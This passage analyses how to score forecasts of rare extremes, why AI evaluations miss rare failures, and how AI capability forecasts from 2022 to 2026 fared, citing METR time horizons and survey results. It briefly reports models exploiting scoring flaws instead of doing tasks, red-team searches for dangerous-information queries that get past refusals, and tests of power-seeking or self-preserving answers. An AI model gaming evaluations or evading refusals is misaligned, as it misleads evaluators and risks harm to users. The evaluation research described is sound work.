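The proof mixes a little of a heavier-tailed distribution H into the truth, so that F* = (1 − λ)G + λH. Far enough out, H supplies nearly all the probability, so F* has the tail index of H even if λ is one in a million. To see why the score barely changes, imagine that outcomes came from the mixture F* itself. A proper score would then give F* an expected penalty no worse than that of G. Such outcomes come from G with probability 1 − λ and from H with probability λ, so whatever F* loses to G on the first kind, it must make up on the second. As λ shrinks, outcomes from H become too rare to make up for more than a tiny loss. Formally,

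S(F*, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (S(G, H) − S(H, H)),

and the right-hand side goes to zero with λ.

For example, suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3, and a forecaster puts 99.9% weight on that distribution and 0.1% on a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. The forecaster's probability of exceeding 100 is then one in a million, about 300 million times too high. Under the log score, this lowers the forecaster's score by at most 0.001 per question compared with forecasting the true distribution, or about 1 point over a thousand questions.

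The CRPS also barely penalizes the more dangerous error of ignoring a real source of catastrophes. If outcomes follow the mixture and a forecaster reports the plain exponential, their expected CRPS is worse by about 0.0000001, on an average score of about 1.5.

Asking directly for the tail index does not help, because no scoring function always favors the correct index. When two distributions with different indices are mixed in any proportion, the mixture has the smaller index. But expected scores change gradually as the share of the heavier distribution rises from zero, so a scoring function that favors the larger index at zero still favors it at a small enough share above zero, where the smaller index is correct. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that in practice people usually want something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which a scoring function can assess. A tail expectation can't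 be scored alone, but it can be scored together with the quantile at which the tail begins.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using many proper scores at once does not solve the problem of comparing tail forecasts. Suppose a collection of proper scores guarantees that, when outcomes follow a distribution G, every forecast with a heavier tail than G scores worse than G by at least a fixed amount on at least one score. Then, if outcomes instead follow any heavier-tailed distribution, some scores in the collection penalize G by arbitrarily large amounts. Such a collection could show whether a tail was right or wrong, but it could not rank two forecasters who were both somewhat wrong, which is the usual situation.

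### Counting exceedances and measuring excesses

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail for calibration instead of scoring it. They ask two questions about a high threshold t and repeat them as t rises.

The occurrence ratio measures whether outcomes exceed a threshold t as often as the forecasts implied. It is the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. If 100 forecasts each gave a 5% chance of exceeding t and 10 outcomes did, the ratio is 2, meaning outcomes exceeded t twice as often as forecast.

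The second is whether the outcomes that pass t exceed it by as much as the forecasts implied. For each one, the analyst computes

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than y, given that it passed t. If the forecasts are right, the z values spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an outcome of 200 hours and a threshold of 100, z is 0.67 for the wide forecaster and 0.98 for the narrow one. Values bunched near 1 mean that the forecast tails are too thin.

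Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who halves every exceedance probability but keeps the right shape above t passes the second check and fails the first. Another forecaster might be right about how often extremes occur but wrong about which occasions are dangerous, and would then underestimate the size of the extremes. Allen and colleagues combine the checks by dividing the number of outcomes above t with z of at most u by the same sum of forecast probabilities. A plot of this ratio against u should lie on the diagonal.

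They applied this to 81,548 rain forecasts issued one day ahead for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Their thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres were roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past rainfall. Two statistical corrections of the raw forecasts, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes, both looked well calibrated overall. The logistic version had an average CRPS about 1% better, so an ordinary comparison would have favoured it, but its tail was much too thin.

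The extreme-value version did better but did not pass every test. A p-value is the chance of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the forecasts are calibrated. For the size of the excesses, the p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 from the lowest threshold to the highest, so the version failed at the two lower thresholds. For the number of exceedances, they were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04, so its calibration was doubtful at the highest threshold. The tests also assume independent cases, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day.

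A second weather study shows that judging forecasts only on the extremes that happened can hide overprediction. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of record-breaking heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in a conventional physics-based set of forecasts. A statistical correction cut this to between 9% and 16%, about the same as the better of two AI models. But the corrected forecasts predicted about 1.4 records for each one that happened (an occurrence ratio of 0.72), while the AI model predicted about one (a ratio of 0.97).

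Calibrating the tail can also make the rest of a forecast worse. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained a simple model of UK wind speeds with an added penalty for tail miscalibration. The penalty improved tail calibration by 65% but nearly tripled overall miscalibration.

These checks need many exceedances. With 400, roughly the number in the rain data at 15 millimetres, chance alone moves the occurrence ratio by about 10% either way. With 10, it moves the ratio by about 60%. Collecting 10 exceedances takes about 100 questions if each has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, and about 1,000 if each has a 1% chance.

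### A few dozen AI questions

Forty resolved questions, if they are independent, are enough to show that a forecast is badly wrong about ordinary outcomes. Suppose the narrow and wide forecasters answered 40 questions like the one about time horizons. The forecaster with the correct spread would have a convincing lead in log score, averaging about 32 points if the wide spread is correct and about 13 if the narrow one is.

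The record is also moderately informative at the 10% level. If outcomes exceed a forecaster's 90th percentile 10% of the time, as they should, eight or more of the 40 will do so in only 4% of records. If they exceed it 20% of the time, eight or more will do so in 56% of records. We can learn little from the record at the 1% level. The chance that none of the 40 outcomes exceeds the forecaster's 99th percentile is 67% if the forecaster is right, and 45% if the true chance of exceeding it is 2%.

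Forecasts that differ only in the tail are much harder to separate. Cotra's January quantiles fitted both a log-normal tail and a power law, which gave 1% and 5% chances, respectively, of passing 100 hours. Suppose two forecasters disagreed in this way on 40 independent questions. If the log-normal is right, its expected lead is 1.6 points of log score, equivalent to odds of about five to one. If the power law is right, its expected lead is 5.6 points, all from outcomes above 100 hours. Forty questions would contain about two such outcomes on average, and none 13% of the time. Beyond the largest outcome on record, the scores provide almost no evidence about which forecaster has the better tail.

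Real AI questions are less informative than this because they are often not independent. Organisers can still avoid the forecaster's dilemma by publishing all the questions in advance and setting a high threshold for each, such as the level that the first pooled forecast gave the outcome a 10% chance of exceeding. They should then report every result, including the unsurprising ones.

Scoring these forecasts also requires measuring outcomes accurately enough to know which ones were extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained 795,818 cases of record heat and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both, and the choice between them changed which forecasts looked better. Measurements of AI time horizons have the same problem. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was too wide to tell whether the model had passed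 a threshold of 40 hours.

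## What evaluations can miss

Before an AI company releases a model, it tests the model and uses the results to forecast how the model will behave for users. The forecast can be wrong if there are too few trials to catch a rare failure, or if the tasks are too easy to show how capable the model is. The evaluators may also fail to get the model's best performance, or test something other than what people will use it for.

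### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. If the failure rate were higher than that, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

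If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about a million failures. A rate of 1 in a million would still produce about 1,000 failures, and 3,000 trials would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing one. Showing with the same confidence that a billion uses will produce less than one failure on average would take about three billion trials without a failure.

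The bound is a worst case, but a forecast also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. Someone who thought every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely would now expect about 330,000 failures in the billion uses. Someone who thought every order of magnitude between 1 in a billion and 1 equally likely would now forecast a median of about 430 failures and a mean of about 27,000. The mean is much higher because most of the expected failures come from high rates that this person considers unlikely.

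A small test also gives little idea of how bad a failure can be. If harm per failure follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the worst of three failures typically causes harm of about 3, while the worst of 1,000 typically causes about 130.

Repeating the same test adds less evidence than the number of trials suggests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If 3,000 trials consist of six runs on each of 500 prompts, and runs on the same prompt always agree, they amount to 500 independent trials, and the bound is 6 in 1,000.

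### Extrapolating from near misses

Two queries can both produce harmless answers in a test even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that a test did not show. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability, and they either calculate it from the model's output probabilities or estimate it by sampling many answers to the query.

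The method then extrapolates from the most failure-prone queries in the test:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, as a function of the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. The score at that point, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

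The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the tail probability falls exponentially as the score rises. Under this assumption, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

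Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the 1% most likely to fail each have a failure probability p of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. Between those two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will fail about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

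Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information that the models had been trained to refuse, covering 19 topics. For most forecasts, they started from 100 to 1,000 queries and extrapolated to as many as about 1,000 times that number. They compared the results with those of a simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to −ln p using all the test queries. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

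| Forecast quantity | Typical miss, extreme-value method | Typical miss, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure in use | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The last two rows start from 1,000 test queries. The extreme-value method did much better, but its average error was still large, at 50-fold. Because the probabilities were mostly tiny, this amounted to less than two percentage points on average. Forecasts of the worst query came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, which would make the method's errors heavy-tailed too.

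The extreme-value method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used the extreme-value method to choose between two models for generating test prompts, and its overestimates grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

Results were better in two other settings. When the researchers estimated probabilities by sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, their forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of 1.5. They also forecast whether any of 100,000 sets of instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would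 do in open-ended work.

Nobody has checked these forecasts at the scale of a real release. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses extrapolates across six orders of magnitude, about twice as far as the experiments went. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, but over that distance a small error in the fitted slope becomes a large error in the forecast. In the example above, a query that fails at least half the time should appear about once in 2.4 billion queries. That forecast assumes −ln p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. If it fell by 40% instead, such a query would appear once in 120 million, and if it fell by 30%, once in 18 billion. A fit to ten data points can easily leave that much doubt about the slope.

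The method also assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. Attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and customers find new uses for it, so the worst case may come from a kind of query that no test included.

### When the tasks run out

A student who scores full marks on an exam may know only slightly more than it covers, or far more. The same problem affects METR's time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced.

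METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t,

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(a/b) hours. It describes how hard the tasks are for people. The model usually takes much less time to do them.

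METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, to locate that horizon. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours, and a model's odds of success fall by about 40% each time the length doubles (b = 0.5). If the model succeeds on 60% of the 16-hour tasks, its horizon is 28 hours. If it succeeds on 80%, its horizon is 109 hours. A model with a true success rate of 70% could easily get either result by chance on 20 such tasks.

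METR tried to prevent this problem by enlarging its task suite in January 2026. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of at least 8 hours grew from 14 to 31. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11. The larger suite narrowed the intervals, but three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans a factor of 12.

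Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted the suite. Cotra reports that it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Longer tasks were also more likely than short ones to have an estimated human completion time instead of a measured one. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks across the suite that had no valid measurement. The interval for the model's horizon extended a factor of 5.5 above the central estimate of 12 hours but only a factor of 2.3 below it, because too few tasks remained unsolved to rule out a much higher horizon.

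As fewer tasks remained that were hard enough to test the models, choices about the analysis affected the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one statistical mistake lowered time horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

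Replacing the tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time the tasks are ready, models may be able to solve most of them.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on new, harder tasks. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons doubled about every 3.6 months.

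The 27-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the February estimate for Opus 4.6. Nine months at one doubling every 3.6 months is 2.5 doublings, which would raise the February estimate from 12 hours to 68. Even the bottom of the February interval, 5.3 hours, would grow to 30. So either Opus 4.6 was near the bottom of its interval, or the old and new suites do not measure hours in the same way. The suites need not agree, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between human time and difficulty for an AI, already uneven among short tasks, could also change among tasks longer than those METR had.

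A reanalysis on 29 November tested how much the results depend on the human times. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exactly right, although some averages rest on a few attempts and some tasks had no successful attempt at all. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable:

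- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the ratio between an early model's horizon and a later one's does not change. An error that grows with task length would change that ratio. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

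A stable doubling time also leaves future growth uncertain. METR found that for models released up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the later data and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Getting a model's best performance

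A model can fail a test because the evaluators set it up badly. METR therefore tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks first, and uses the results to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix failures unrelated to ability. METR then runs the full suite and checks that the model had enough tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

A modest improvement in setup can greatly increase the measured horizon. With b = 0.5 as before, a change that raised the success rate from 50% to 60% on tasks at the horizon, and improved the odds equally at other lengths, would multiply the horizon by 1.75. That is about three months of progress at the current doubling time. If users later find a better setup than the evaluators did, the model will seem to have gained an ability it already had.

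Evaluations can also overstate capability, because models sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's reviewers look for such runs and re-score them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not test every model. By September 2026 its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no time horizon.

To bring out a dangerous behavior as fully as possible, evaluators search for prompts that produce it or train the model further. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice, and can also miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. A search can show what a model is able to do, but not how often it will do it, which a random sample of queries helps estimate.

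### Testing the wrong thing

Most jobs are messier than METR's standard tasks, which are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored by a program. METR says its human completion times describe a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge, not someone who knows the project. It also found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

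The November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks does not mean that a model can do 27 hours of research planning.

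Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work is enormous. Naam converted models' scores on a capability index into METR time horizons at 80% success and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside those companies. The converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, against about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data. This comparison probably exaggerates the error in METR's own results, because the 26.7-hour figure was extrapolated beyond the range that METR could measure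 reliably. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. But these problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

An evaluation suite can also make a model look less capable than it is. Cotra notes that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and ported a large game, which are well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single horizon is not enough to forecast how a model will do on a particular job.

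### Which suite settles the forecast

The longest 50% time horizon on METR's new suite is 27 hours, so the answer to whether it will exceed 50 hours by the end of 2026 is so far no. Extrapolating from the February estimate at a doubling time of 3.6 months would give yes, and the old suite could not have settled the question directly because its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's January median of 24 hours looks close to the new figure, while the March guess of more than 100 looks far too high. If the human times were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

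Doubling times can also depend on which tasks are in the suite. ErnestScribbler varied the human times but not the tasks. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimated pace of progress rose a lot when METR added longer tasks in January. METR attributed the changes in individual horizons from that update mainly to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs.

Anyone writing a forecasting question about time horizons should name the version of METR's task suite and specify what happens if METR replaces it. If METR also tests older models on the new suite, scorers can measure how much the new tasks changed those models' horizons and adjust the threshold to match. Without such a rule, a forecaster's score may depend more on METR's choice of tasks than on how well they predicted the models' capabilities.

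## How far forecasts of AI capability missed, 2022 to 2026

Several groups have made numerical forecasts of AI capability since 2022, and enough outcomes are now known to check them. Most forecasts were too low, a few were close, and some were too high. Occasionally the same people overestimated AI on some questions and underestimated it on others.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts in fields such as AI, climate or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved when the Institute published its results. Four of those concerned AI: scores on MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts),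 and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

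If these are the chances of a result at least this good, the QuALITY score was a mild surprise for the superforecasters, who should expect one that large one time in five. Olympiad gold was a severe surprise, which they should expect about one time in 43.

Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the experts' joint probability for the four results about 65 times the superforecasters'. This overstates the evidence in the experts' favour, because the results were not independent.

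By contrast, forecasters in the same tournament greatly overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million, which was 60 times too high.

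On all six of these questions, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. As a result, the experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend.

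The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people answered. They were not typical, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

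| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
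| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The OSWorld forecast first looked more accurate than it was, because Epoch AI's analysis used a score of 66.3%, which Epoch later corrected. The big benchmark miss was on Cybench, where forecasters expected the best model to fail 38% of tasks, but it failed 18%.

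A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI infers from their explanations that some judged the test to be hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to hold back high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, though their reasons were plausible. The tasks suit reasoning models, companies compete over the score, and progress is usually quick in the middle of the scale. OpenAI's o3 had also just raised the record from 55% to 71.7%, although the survey's organisers did not update their reference numbers until several weeks after it opened. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that the score did not get closer to 90%.

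Some respondents made the simpler mistake of forecasting a RE-Bench score above 1.82, the average of the problems' estimated maximum scores.

The largest miss was in revenue. The organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling Epoch AI's figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Forecasters overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

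Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and it did. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much a model could help a beginner. A single 30% event happening is weak evidence of that, but the respondents' written reasons support it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, set out a much more detailed path, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the project considers a less central measure.

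In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A leading company was valued at $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

The grade for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

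Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had also found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that METR's 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August, but it did not. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Forecasters now had to decide whether the faster pace would last.

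### Which trend to extend

When Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon in January 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded half the time on tasks of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra was unsure whether the faster recent pace was real and raised the median to 24 hours as a compromise.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos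 Preview.

The table extends each starting point to the end of 2026 at three constant rates. The fastest rate is METR's November estimate, which no forecaster had at the time.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon, from 5 hours in late November 2025 | 80% horizon, from 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run trend) | 19 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 135 days (2025) | 39 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 64 hours | 7.5 hours |
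| Median forecast | 24 hours | 3 to 3.5 hours |

The LEAP medians matched the long-run trend almost exactly. Cotra's median was a little above it, and Cotra's 80th percentile, about 40 hours, matched the 2025 trend. Cotra therefore gave only about a 20% chance to the recent pace continuing or speeding up.

The panel was even more cautious about later years. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Even at the long-run rate of one doubling every 210 days, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April to eight hours in September 2027, so the experts expected growth to slow well below that rate. They were also more cautious than the superforecasters, the reverse of the pattern in 2022.

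Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, explains forecasts that were too low the same way Cotra does. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the faster trend and the slower earlier one. Progress then followed the faster trend.

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers had correctly forecast the end-of-2025 score, yet months later LEAP's members, who had more recent data, gave lower numbers for the end of 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, but models had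 reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd also blames a misreading of how scores rise. When models are improving steadily on a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so a comparable rise from 10% would reach about 20%. Someone who reads the first rise as two points expects 12%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since then. One was that the 80% horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026. That is close to the 5.6 hours that the 2025 trend implies, and the forecast seemed on track in October.

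Revenue forecasts were again too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd's own median forecast for the whole frontier industry, $225 billion by the end of the year, may be too high.

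According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted would take six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

In March, Cotra raised a further problem for forecasts of time horizons longer than 100 hours. A team can split a month-long project into parts, though it can't usefully split the debugging of a single error. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and the time horizon would stop measuring anything. Cotra expects splitting projects this way to work only in part, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself take a skilled person two months.

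### Ten milestones

The January forecasts also covered ten practical tasks, two in each of five areas. Cotra gave the easier task in each pair about an 80% chance of being achieved in 2026 and the harder one about 20%. A review in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, describes their status on 13 August.

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
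| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not met |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a first-rate ten-hour text adventure | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

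If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should happen by the end of the year, four from the easier column and one from the harder. Three or four in seven and a half months is close to that pace, so the count alone does not show that the forecasts were too low. Cotra's judgment is based on the timing within each area. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, games were somewhat ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on schedule. Overall, milestones seemed to be arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

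It is unclear whether an AI agent could write a paper for a top journal. Agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people doubted that an agent could explain such a result well enough to write the paper. The tasks may also overstate AI capability. Planned Obsolescence notes that Cotra chose them partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

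### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

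Forecasters on Metaculus were closer when asked whether anyone, human or AI, would succeed. In early 2025, 182 people gave a combined 58% on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* By that November, 61 forecasters on a different Metaculus question put the median date for the next solution at September 2031, which implies less than a 50% chance before 2028. Nothing had happened in between to make a solution less likely, so a reader who looked up only one question would have missed a disagreement between two groups of users.

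Some developments that forecasters considered unlikely did not happen. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether an AI would do so before July 2025. The median forecast from 73 people was 1%, and no AI system solved one by then.

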